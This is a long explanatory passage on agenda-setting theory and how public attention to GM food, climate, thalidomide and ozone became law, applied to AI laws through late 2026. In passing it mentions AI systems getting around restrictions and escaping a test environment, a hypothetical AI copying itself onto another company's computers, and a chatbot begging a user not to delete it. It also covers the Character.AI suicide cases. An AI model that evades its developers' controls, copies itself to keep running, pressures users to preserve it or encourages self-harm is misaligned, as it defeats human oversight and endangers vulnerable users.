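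European attention to genetically modified food peaked in the late 1990s. In 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on British television that modified potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, later judged the research flawed, but by early 1999 British newspapers were already full of stories about "Frankenfood". An American professor of English had coined the word in a 1992 letter to *The New York Times*, but Americans didn't take up the frightening label.

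In Europe, the view that prevailed was that genetically modified crops were unnatural and that consumers had a right to refuse them. Refusing was easy because the crops mostly helped farmers and shoppers could buy ordinary food at nearly the same price, so supermarkets competed to remove modified ingredients. European governments also stopped approving new modified crops for several years. When approvals resumed in 2004, each crop needed its own decision, which gave campaigners regular chances to revive the argument.

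The hostility lasted for more than a decade. In a 2010 survey for the European Commission, opponents of genetically modified food outnumbered supporters by about three to one. By 2019 the subject seems to have mattered less. When another European survey asked people to choose their main worries from a list of food risks, 27% picked genetically modified ingredients, while 44% picked antibiotic, hormone and steroid residues in meat.

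In the United States, the dominant framing was that genetically modified crops were ordinary food. Scholars often attribute this to Americans' greater trust in their food regulators. *Risk Communication in Asian Countries* (2020) cites work by Matthew Nisbet and Mike Huge on plant biotechnology as evidence that not every issue goes through Downs's five stages. US attention rose again from about 2012, when campaigners in several states demanded labels, but never reached European levels.

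In a 2014 Pew survey, 57% of American adults called genetically modified food generally unsafe to eat. But in a 2013 survey by William Hallman and colleagues at Rutgers University, only 7% mentioned genetic modification when asked what else they wanted to see on food labels. When asked directly, 73% said that labeling it should be compulsory. So a large majority can dislike a technology for twenty years, and favor action against it, without thinking about it much.

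### Climate change

Climate change comes closest to repeating Downs's cycle without completing it. It became major news in the United States in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress during a heat wave that global warming had begun. Since then, attention has surged around summits, scientific reports, films, protests and political fights. Conway and colleagues found five peaks in news coverage between 2008 and 2025. One came with the 2009 Copenhagen summit, and two others came with Donald Trump's election in 2016 and his announcement the next year that the US would leave the Paris climate agreement.

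Individual surges of attention still fade. The British channel Sky News launched a daily climate show in April 2021, ahead of a summit in Glasgow, but twelve months later moved it from prime time to the middle of the afternoon (Hulme, 2022, *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?*).

Public worry about global warming has also risen and fallen. In Gallup's polls, 41% of Americans worried "a great deal" about it in 2007, 25% in 2011 and 45% in 2017. The low point came after a deep recession, but this is weak evidence that economic fears reduced climate fears, since worry about the climate held up during COVID-19. Politics had also changed. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined dozens of surveys from 2002 to 2010 and found that politicians' statements and votes had a large effect on concern, while new scientific information had very little.

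Republicans and Democrats moved apart on global warming, which the national average doesn't show. In the late 1990s, roughly half of each party told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, and about four in ten Republicans did. Scientists had become more certain over that decade, so the evidence alone can't explain why Republicans became less convinced.

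Party leaders are a better explanation. After the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a treaty that would have limited American emissions, climate change became a question of taxes and regulation, on which the parties already disagreed. Fossil fuel companies and conservative research groups also paid for campaigns that cast doubt on the science. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula report that news coverage contained many more messages from leading Democrats than from Republican skeptics. They argue that many Republican voters reacted against the Democrats they saw promoting the issue. If so, a famous supporter from one party can draw attention to an issue while making the other party's voters less likely to accept it.

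In the United States, most Democrats accepted that climate change was a dangerous problem caused by fossil fuels, while many Republicans came to see the proposed remedies as the bigger threat, and neither view prevailed. This conflict has helped keep the issue in the news for more than three decades, because every change of government reopens the debate over climate policy. Regular summits and new weather disasters have also helped.

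### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials on the scale of atoms and molecules, seemed likely to cause the next great scare. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler had described how tiny machines that copied themselves might consume all life on Earth, a scenario that became known as "gray goo". Bill Joy warned about the same danger in 2000, in the essay that Field later gave to AI experts, and Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* was about a swarm of deadly nanomachines. Scientists and officials who had watched the European revolt against genetically modified food expected a similar revolt against nanotechnology.

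Nanotechnology never caused widespread public alarm, mainly because few people were paying attention to it. In 2009 Terre Satterfield and colleagues combined 22 surveys from North America, Europe and Japan. About half of respondents knew nothing about nanotechnology. Those who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered those who expected the opposite by three to one, and about 44% weren't sure. The framing of nanotechnology as scientific and economic progress prevailed largely because few people contested it.

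Nanotechnology had at least one safety scare. In March 2006, about a hundred people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, and the manufacturer recalled it. German authorities later found that the spray contained no nanoparticles, and news coverage faded. Nobody can know what would have happened if it had contained them. But the real products of nanotechnology were things like sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers, in which reporters could find very little that resembled the self-replicating machines of the "gray goo" scenario.

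Public calm about nanotechnology could also have been fragile, and more information would not necessarily have brought people together. In an experiment with more than 1,800 Americans, Dan Kahan and colleagues gave only some of them balanced information about the technology's risks and benefits. Those who didn't receive it had similar opinions despite their different cultural values. The information made people who favored free markets and individual choice more positive, and people who favored equality and collective action more negative.

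### Social media

Social media is a fifth case, in which people used a technology every day for years before they began to worry about it. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who said that technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019. Over those years, news organizations reported on Russian propaganda on Facebook and on Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, but both scandals eventually dropped out of the headlines.

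Concern then turned to harm to children, and this concern has lasted longer. The share of American teenagers who told Pew that social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age rose from 32% in 2022 to 48% in a survey published in 2025. Only 14% said that it had a mostly negative effect on them personally. Teenagers have kept using these services, so daily use doesn't prevent concern, though it may make people less willing to give the product up. Leaked company documents, parents' testimony and lawsuits have continued to produce news stories long after social media stopped being new.

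### How does AI compare?

AI partly fits Downs's description of a problem that fades. Most people haven't suffered serious harm from it, and many benefit. Half of American adults say it is good for them personally. AI would fit less well if job loss became widespread, because far more than 15% of people could then be suffering. AI is also still exciting, unlike the problems that Downs expected the public to forget. New systems and incidents keep appearing, so the public may take longer to tire of the issue.

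The fear that people will lose control of AI is close to the runaway framing of nuclear power, which critics also developed before any disaster. But Three Mile Island was a single accident at a known place with an obvious owner, while harm from AI may consist of thousands of separate frauds or layoffs whose victims don't know that AI was involved. Opponents could also fight each nuclear plant during the years it took to build. They can fight data centers the same way, but a company can release a new model to millions of people within hours.

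American opinion on genetically modified food is similar to American opinion on AI: most people say they are worried when a pollster asks, but very few bring it up themselves. The European revolt against modified food would be harder to repeat with AI, because it depended on shoppers who gained almost nothing from the crops and could avoid them cheaply. Someone who uses a chatbot at work every day would lose more by giving it up. AI that people don't choose, such as software that screens job applicants, is more like an unwanted ingredient.

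The politics of AI resemble those of climate change in the late 1990s, before the parties had fully taken sides. Democrats are already more worried about AI than Republicans, and prominent politicians could widen the gap by taking up the issue, as they did with climate change. But AI systems have changed a great deal in the past year, while a person sees only a small change in the climate over a decade.

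AI's rapid change can make a criticism outdated. Before ChatGPT, the most common complaint about AI in leading American newspapers was that it didn't work very well. Americans now most fear hacking and job losses, which are worse if AI does work well. Critics of nuclear power could repeat the same arguments for twenty years because reactors barely changed, but critics of AI may have to replace theirs much more often. They could also lose credibility if today's systems quickly prove a warning wrong.

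Nanotechnology showed that expert warnings and frightening stories aren't enough to hold public attention. But most people never knowingly used nanotechnology, and its imagined dangers remained fictional. More than a billion people use AI, and its developers have themselves reported systems that broke rules or got around restrictions. This makes AI more like social media, where people could compare what they read in the news with what they saw at home, such as a child who wasn't sleeping.

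## When does public attention lead to new law?

Most bursts of public attention produce no new law, and many laws pass with hardly anyone noticing. A scandal can push a law through in weeks, but usually only if somebody has already written most of it. In 1962, a drug disaster led the US Congress to pass a stalled bill whose sponsor had mainly wanted to lower drug prices. In 1987, governments agreed to limit chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, even though nobody could see or feel the damage.

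### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why officials in Washington ignore an idea for years and then suddenly treat it as urgent. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on his 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transportation policy. He concluded that three processes, which he called streams, run largely independently of each other.

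In the problem stream, officials start to see a condition as something the government should fix, perhaps because of a disaster, new statistics or complaints about an existing program. In the policy stream, civil servants, academics and lobbyists draft and revise proposals, often long before anyone asks for them. In the politics stream, elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups change what politicians are willing to do.

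A policy window is a short period in which the three streams can join. According to *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, "policy entrepreneurs" often join them. These are people who spend a lot of time and energy persuading others that their favorite solution fits the current problem. The solution can therefore be older than the problem. Kingdon took this idea from a 1972 theory of organizations in which, according to the summary in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), problems, solutions and participants combine in unpredictable ways.

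Suppose a children's charity in Nora's state drafted an age-check bill for chatbots in 2023, but the committee chair refused to consider it. Three years later, Nora's story leads the local news and an election replaces the chair, so the charity has a window to get the bill passed. The news would have changed nothing if the old chair had stayed, and legislators might have spent the whole window arguing about what to write if the charity hadn't already drafted a bill.

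### Which disasters change the agenda?

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters affect the problem stream. He defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals a danger of greater harm, and that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. In *After Disaster*, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States.

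He found that earthquakes did more than hurricanes to promote policies that reduce future damage. Seismologists and engineers had organized around earthquake safety, so after each large quake they could tell Congress what to do. No comparable national group had organized around hurricanes, and hearings after them dealt mostly with relief for victims.

Oil spills had the clearest effect on legislation. Congress had argued for about 14 years over who should pay for spills when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Television showed dying birds and blackened beaches, so it was hard to claim that nothing serious had happened. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill. The damage from Three Mile Island was much harder to see, and well-organized supporters and opponents of nuclear power fought over what the accident meant.

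An AI accident could leave clear evidence of harm, or it could be open to conflicting interpretations. A death after months of recorded conversations with a chatbot leaves evidence that a jury can read. If an AI system escapes from a test environment and does no damage, campaigners can call it a warning, and the company can say that its safeguards worked.

### Why does policy stay the same for so long?

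In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that policy stays stable for long periods and then changes suddenly. They called this pattern *punctuated equilibrium*, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology. Most of the time, a small group of officials, companies and specialists runs a policy area without interference from the rest of the government. This arrangement depends on a favorable *policy image* (the usual way of understanding the subject) and on a *venue* (the institution with authority over it).

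Policy changes quickly when both the description of an issue and the venue that handles it change. Critics who are losing in one venue describe the issue differently to interest another, such as a court or a state legislature. The new venue holds its own inquiries, which spread the new description and attract more venues. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* describes this as a move from negative feedback, which keeps change slow, to positive feedback, which can make it explosive.

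A single federal agency once both promoted and regulated nuclear power, supervised by one congressional committee that favored the industry. Courts, state governments and other congressional committees listened to critics who described nuclear power as dangerous. Congress broke up the agency in 1974 and abolished the committee in 1977, so the industry had lost its protected position before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

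Budgets show a similar pattern. Jones and Baumgartner examined yearly changes in US federal spending categories and found far more very small and very large changes than a bell curve would produce. This fits the theory but doesn't help predict the year in which a jump will happen. A budget can also jump because of a war or a recession, with no change in a policy's image.

Many institutions could take up an AI issue, and the way the issue is framed affects which one does. An injury to a child is a matter for a state consumer-protection office or a jury, while a system that could help build weapons falls to national security officials, who may prefer to deal with it in private.

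### How far does the news move politicians?

News coverage influences what politicians talk about much more than what they enact. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) reviewed 19 studies of ordinary political periods. Almost half found that the media had a strong effect on politicians' priorities, four found a considerable effect, three a weak one, and four hardly any.

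Much of the disagreement arose because researchers had measured different things. Those who found strong effects had all looked at *symbolic* agendas, such as presidential speeches, which may have no practical consequences. Studies of *substantial* agendas, such as legislation and spending, found much weaker effects. A governor can express outrage about Nora's chatbot an hour after the story appears, while a law needs votes, negotiations and an agency to enforce it. Walgrave and Van Aelst therefore expect fast reactions to be mostly symbolic and slow ones to be mostly substantial.

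The influence of news coverage also depends on the issue. Coverage may sway politicians more when they can't observe a problem for themselves, when the problem is new, when one institution is clearly responsible for it, and when the coverage points to a definite solution. Extinction risk from AI meets the first two conditions but not the others, because reports on it contain many "ifs" and no single government could remove the danger. A proposed data center comes closer to meeting the last two, because a local council can refuse it a permit.

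Van Aelst (2014) explains in *Media, political agendas and public policy* that politicians follow the news as a substitute for public opinion and for clues about what other politicians are planning. In a study of Israel's parliament, members' belief that the media influenced the public affected their work there, so coverage can affect legislators even if it persuades no voters.

Public attention can also slow a law down. Heavy coverage sometimes makes officials feel they must decide immediately, but Van Aelst cites research on the US Congress in which more coverage sometimes created conflict and delayed bills. A useful but dull proposal for testing AI systems might pass more easily with little news coverage.

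As with public opinion, it is hard to tell whether media coverage causes policy changes or follows them. Kingdon's interviewees mostly thought that the media reported what the government was already doing, and *One concept, many interpretations* confirms that scholars still disagree about the media's causal role. During election campaigns, parties seem to influence journalists more than the reverse, so AI would probably become a campaign issue more because candidates raised it than because reporters did.

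### Does demand fall once a law passes?

A successful law can reduce public demand for more laws. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compares the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops once it is warm enough. In his model:

R = P* − P

P* is the amount of policy the public wants, P is the amount it has, and R is its demand for more. His formula for the most important problem uses the same gap between wishes and reality, but R can also be negative. This happens when the government does more than people want, and they ask for less.

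Suppose people want AI regulation at 70 on a 100-point scale, and the actual level is 30. Demand for more regulation is the difference, 40. If a new law raises regulation to 55, demand falls to 15, even though nobody has become less worried. If a disaster then raises the level people want to 90, demand goes back up to 35. A campaigner who saw only the drop from 40 to 15 might wrongly conclude that the public had stopped caring.

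Wlezien tested the model with American surveys that asked whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. He subtracted the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little" and compared changes in the result with changes in the money Congress approved between 1977 and 1991. When Congress approved more for defense, demand for more defense spending fell. The same happened across a set of five social programs.

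The public doesn't respond to policy changes automatically. *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, a Niskanen Center interview on later research, claims that the response holds on average, over decades, in large and prominent areas such as defense and health. *Trends in Public Support for Welfare Spending* (Wlezien and Soroka, 2019) notes that welfare spending grew for years while demand for more of it stayed fairly level. The level of spending people preferred must therefore have been rising too.

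People can respond only to policies they have heard about, and AI law is harder to follow than defense spending. A strict but obscure testing rule might leave public demand for regulation unchanged, while a weak law with a televised signing ceremony could satisfy people, at least until the next incident, without making anyone safer.

### Thalidomide: a drug disaster and a bill about prices

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee investigated the American drug industry around 1960, partly because of its high profits. He wanted to cut prices, shorten patents, restrict marketing and make companies prove that their drugs worked. *Orphans in the Market* reports that his bill lacked support in the Senate, and the news site Capital & Main blames industry lobbying for that.

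Existing law required companies to show only that a drug was safe. They could start selling it 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found it unsafe, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. In 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

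Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, but *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* recounts that Kefauver told the press about the drug's effects in July 1962 to revive his bill. On July 15, *The Washington Post* put Kelsey on its front page as the heroine who had kept the drug off the U.S. market. Americans then learned that the company had already given over 2.5 million tablets to doctors for loosely supervised trials, and that about 20,000 patients had taken them. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant. Counts of the American babies harmed range from 12 to "fewer than 50".

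Within a few weeks, President Kennedy went from opposing Kefauver's bill to calling it too weak, according to *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (Hooper and Henderson, 2024). He signed the revised bill on October 10, according to the FDA's history, 87 days after the *Post* article. Congress had removed most of the provisions on price competition. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, wait for the FDA's approval, and report on their trials.

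In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was ready, Kefauver was the entrepreneur, and the disaster changed the politics. It is less clear whether the law addressed the harm. Hooper and Henderson, writing in a libertarian magazine, point out that thalidomide worked well as a sedative but was unsafe, and that the FDA could already reject unsafe drugs. They also cite two drug researchers who think the new rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the usual animal tests would have missed the birth defects.

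This criticism of the requirement to prove effectiveness is strong, but it overlooks the trials. Doctors handed out tablets with few records, and those tablets harmed American babies. The new law tightened the rules for such trials. It also ended approval by default, which made the country less dependent on one stubborn reviewer.

The law had drawbacks. Approvals of new drugs fell from an average of 46.2 a year to 15.7 in the following decade. Some of the missing drugs were presumably useless, but Hooper and Henderson cite the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded that the rules had kept out good drugs as well as bad, like an arbitrary quota.

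### Ozone: agreement on an invisible risk

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Nobody could see this happening, and the worst effects were decades away. But one of the predicted effects was skin cancer, which people already knew about, and they could easily respond by not buying CFC sprays. Many Americans stopped buying them, and the United States banned most of them in 1978, after which public interest faded.

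Officials kept working, and Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, pressed governments to negotiate. In March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs, and they agreed to keep negotiating over limits. Two months later, British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole.

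The ozone hole revived public attention, but the negotiators relied on the broader theory that CFCs would thin the ozone layer everywhere. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that they set the hole aside because scientists had not yet established its cause. An American environmental group had also sued the government in 1984, and the settlement set a deadline for a decision on regulating CFCs.

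Industry's position made agreement easier. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, announced in 1986 that it would support international limits. CFCs brought in only a small part of DuPont's revenue, and the company expected it could sell substitutes. American producers also preferred a treaty to another American law that didn't apply to foreign competitors.

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed richer countries to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Unlike the thalidomide law, the treaty dealt directly with the cause of the harm. Halving CFC use was not enough to protect the ozone layer, but the treaty required regular scientific reviews, and governments used them to tighten the limits. By 1992, they had agreed that richer countries would stop producing CFCs by 1996.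 According to a UN-backed assessment in 2022, the ozone layer over Antarctica is expected to recover by about 2066.

Governments agreed to limit CFCs because of a forecast, before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole, which offers some encouragement to people who worry about AI catastrophe. As with CFCs, only a few companies make the most advanced AI. But those companies can't switch to a harmless substitute, and AI is the center of their business. In that respect AI is closer to fossil fuels, which have been much harder to limit than CFCs.

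### Can anyone spot a window in advance?

A policy window is easy to find in hindsight, because a researcher can say that the streams joined if a bill passed and that they didn't if it failed. DeLeo and colleagues found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied Kingdon's framework, but they acknowledge complaints that such work lacks rigor and that researchers define the framework's terms differently. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) similarly argues that the framework is popular because its concepts fit almost any case, which is also its weakness.

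Thalidomide and ozone are famous because they led to new laws, so they can't show how often similar opportunities fail to. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Polls put public support for wider background checks on gun buyers at around 90%. Someone using Kingdon's framework that January could easily have concluded that a policy window was open. In April 2013, a proposal for wider checks, sponsored by a senator from each party, failed in the Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

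Policy also changes without public attention, and research that covers only issues in the news will miss those changes. The Vienna Convention came before the discovery of the ozone hole made headlines, and four American states denied AI legal personhood with little sign that voters had asked for it. Walgrave and Van Aelst cite a study of three safety laws in the US Senate in which coverage in *The New York Times* followed the legislation rather than leading it. Quiet changes often suit organized interests, which keep watching after the public has stopped.

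### A checklist for AI

The theories are more useful as a list of questions to answer before a vote than as an explanation afterwards. For any AI harm that is getting attention, these seem the most important:

1. Has someone already drafted a workable bill or rule?
2. Does it have a sponsor with the power and patience to carry it?
3. Which institution can decide, and do opponents have enough votes there to block it?
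4. Can people see the harm, and is an organized group ready to explain what should follow?
5. Can the companies involved comply without giving up their main business?
6. Would the proposal have prevented the harm that drew attention, or does it solve another problem?
7. Do people think that an existing law already deals with it?

The sixth question is about whether a law would help, and the others are about whether it will pass. A forecaster who recorded a probability along with the answers could later use the outcome to judge whether the checklist was useful.

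Suppose a teenager dies after a chatbot encouraged her to hurt herself, in a state where a senior legislator already has an age-check bill. Most of the conditions favor a new law, although an age check might not have helped her if she was 18. Now suppose an advanced AI system copies itself onto another company's computers and the engineers delete it the same day. A new law is less likely in this case because there is little visible damage, several governments could claim responsibility for responding, and a strict remedy would threaten the developer's main product. The bill already written and in the news that week could easily be the age-check bill, which would not address self-copying.

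## Which framings of AI harm have changed policy so far?

Concern about catastrophic risk has led to more law than its low place in the polls suggests, although most of that law only requires companies to publish plans and report accidents. Concern about harm to children has led to quick action in several American states, and local opposition to data centers has led to the strictest rules, including outright bans. Americans fear job loss far more than extinction, but legislators have done very little about job loss. The debate over AI moral status has affected law mainly in the four states that deny AI personhood.

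These results bind companies to different degrees. A law can carry fines. A government testing institute can study a problem but often can't order a company to act on it. A company can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient. A failed bill binds nobody, but its sponsor can reuse parts of it.

| Measure | Main harm | Kind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Catastrophic risk | Voluntary commitment | Signed 2023, never binding |
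| UK AI Security Institute | Catastrophic risk | Institution | Operating |
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophic risk | Failed bill | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Law | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Law | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Catastrophic risk, copyright | Law | Enforceable since August 2026 |
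| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Catastrophic risk | Federal bill | Not passed |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Sexual deepfakes | Federal law | Fully in force since May 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Law | In force since January 2026 |
| California AB 1064 | Chatbots and children | Failed bill | Vetoed October 2025 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Bias | Law | Replaced by a narrower law due in January 2027 |
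| California SB 7 | Automated firing and discipline | Failed bill | Vetoed October 2025 |

### What has fear of catastrophe produced?

Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 came five months after the extinction statement. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared there that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. They committed to little beyond further cooperation.

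The public warnings that came before the summit weren't its only cause. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak also wanted to make Britain a center for AI safety. In April 2023, before the extinction statement, his government announced the task force that later became its AI Safety Institute.

The United States created a similar institute. Both survived after their governments lost interest in extinction risk, as Downs would have expected, but they were renamed. Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The British institute still tests the strongest models for dangerous abilities.

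At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would respond. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had gone further by requiring developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which he could do without a vote in Congress.

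California offers the best comparison because the same governor dealt with two bills from the same sponsor. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause a disaster, such as an attack with mass casualties, and be able to shut it down. The state could have sued them if they broke the rules and a disaster followed. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it could give people a false sense of security by singling out expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

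Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. It makes the largest developers publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies with billions in revenue.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that made it similar to SB 53. The changes removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

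Rising public alarm doesn't seem to explain why SB 53 succeeded where SB 1047 failed, since governments were paying less attention to extinction by 2025 than they had in 2023. The bill had changed, and now mostly asked companies for things that many of them had promised in Seoul. Experts whom Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 had also recommended more transparency, which gave him a reason to sign. In terms of the previous section's checklist, SB 53 had a patient sponsor in Wiener, a workable draft, and requirements that companies could meet without giving up their main business.

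The European Union was drafting the most suitable law when ChatGPT appeared. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its draft said almost nothing about models that can do many tasks. EU governments were already discussing rules for these models in 2022. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament demanded much stronger rules, and negotiators agreed on the final version in December 2023.

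Developers of general-purpose models now have to document how they built them and have a copyright policy. For the most powerful models, they must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control among the risks to assess. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies a year later.

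Attention clearly affected the content of the AI Act, but Europe would have had an AI law without it. Legislators could add a chapter to a bill already in progress, which is much easier than starting a new bill. ChatGPT also gave them reasons to act that were unrelated to extinction, such as copyright and misinformation.

### How did the Character.AI cases lead to laws?

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI companion chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and other families later brought similar cases. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

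The lawsuits put pressure on Character.AI before any court had ruled on who was to blame. In November 2025, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will decide those cases. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction, subject to court approval.

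Legislators responded within about a year of Garcia's lawsuit. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to have a way of responding when users show signs of suicidal thinking. California's SB 243, which Garcia supported, has a similar rule and lets people sue companies that break it. Washington and Oregon passed chatbot laws in 2026.

SB 243 would help Nora only a little. If the company knew she was a minor, her chatbot would have to remind her at least every three hours that it isn't human and that she should take a break. She talks to it for four hours on most nights, so she would usually get one reminder. The law also bars chatbots from showing minors sexual images, but it doesn't clearly forbid a chatbot from begging a user not to delete it.

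A stricter bill reached Newsom at the same time. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-injury. On October 13, 2025, Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, saying that AB 1064 might amount to a total ban on minors using the chatbots. The press had been covering Adam Raine's death since August, so the same tragedies and public concern supported both bills. As with SB 1047 and SB 53, Newsom chose the version that companies could accept.

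In these cases, attention came before the policy. It is less clear that a full proposal was ready, since legislators introduced SB 243 only after Garcia had sued. But they could borrow familiar tools, such as warnings, crisis referrals and lawsuits. Years of anger about social media also help explain why legislators moved quickly, because many regretted acting too slowly on that issue.

Congress has moved fastest on sexual deepfakes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2024. One of its best-known supporters was Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had used AI to make fake nude pictures of her. The House passed the bill 409 to 2, and Trump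 signed it in May 2025.

Several things besides Berry's story helped the bill pass. Nearly every state already had a law against sharing real intimate images without consent, so Congress had many examples to copy. Large technology companies supported the bill, and so did Melania Trump, the president's wife. The bill also imposed no requirements on companies that train AI models unless they run platforms that host such images. Civil-liberties groups objected that people could misuse the 48-hour rule to remove lawful material, but they had few allies in Congress.

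### Why is there so little law on bias and jobs?

Concern about bias has led to laws with modest effects. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people to publish an independent bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the law gives employers wide discretion to decide that it doesn't apply to them.

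Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Legislators postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that focuses on telling people when software has influenced an important decision about them. The EU's rules on such uses were due to apply in August 2026, but in May 2026 lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2027. By contrast, since January 2026 Illinois civil rights law has explicitly covered employers whose use of AI discriminates against workers.

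Bursts of public attention played little part in passing these laws. Researchers and campaigners had spent years documenting biased software, and discrimination law already offered legislators a remedy. The lack of public attention may also have made the laws easier to weaken, since few voters would notice if a rule about hiring software were postponed.

Legislators have mostly asked for information about job losses. In March 2025, New York State began asking companies to say on mass-layoff notices whether automation was a reason. California's SB 7 would have stopped employers from relying only on software to fire or discipline workers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Neither measure would stop a company from replacing its staff with AI. This fits Andrew Mamo's admission that politicians have no good answer yet, and is strong evidence that public concern alone doesn't produce law.

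### Did attention change what officials wanted?

Support for regulating AI in general appears to have grown among local US officials after ChatGPT's release. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American towns, cities and counties in spring 2022, before the release, and another 504 a year later. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%.

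| Officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Hatz and colleagues found no significant shift in officials' expectations about any of the AI harms or benefits studied, or in their support for specific policies such as a tax on robots. Officials seem to have come to see AI as an issue governments should deal with, without becoming more afraid of it or deciding what to do. Agenda-setting theory would predict this result.

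The survey can't prove that ChatGPT or the news caused the change. The two groups contained different people, and other events that year could have contributed. The larger rise among Republicans might also be due to chance, because the difference between the parties' increases wasn't statistically significant.

Across both years, 80% of officials favored stricter data privacy rules and 72% favored regulation to make sure AI systems are safe, robust and fair, but only 52% supported bias audits for hiring software. On job losses, 76% favored retraining for workers at risk from automation, but 58% opposed a universal basic income.

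Officials' interest also produced far more bills than laws. Hatz and colleagues cite a count of 191 AI bills in state legislatures in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before. Fourteen of them, about 7%, became law.

Fifty-four percent of the local officials said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Many of them may not have thought of a zoning application as a decision about AI, though by 2026 zoning was where local government had the most power over the industry.

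### What did voters decide about data centers?

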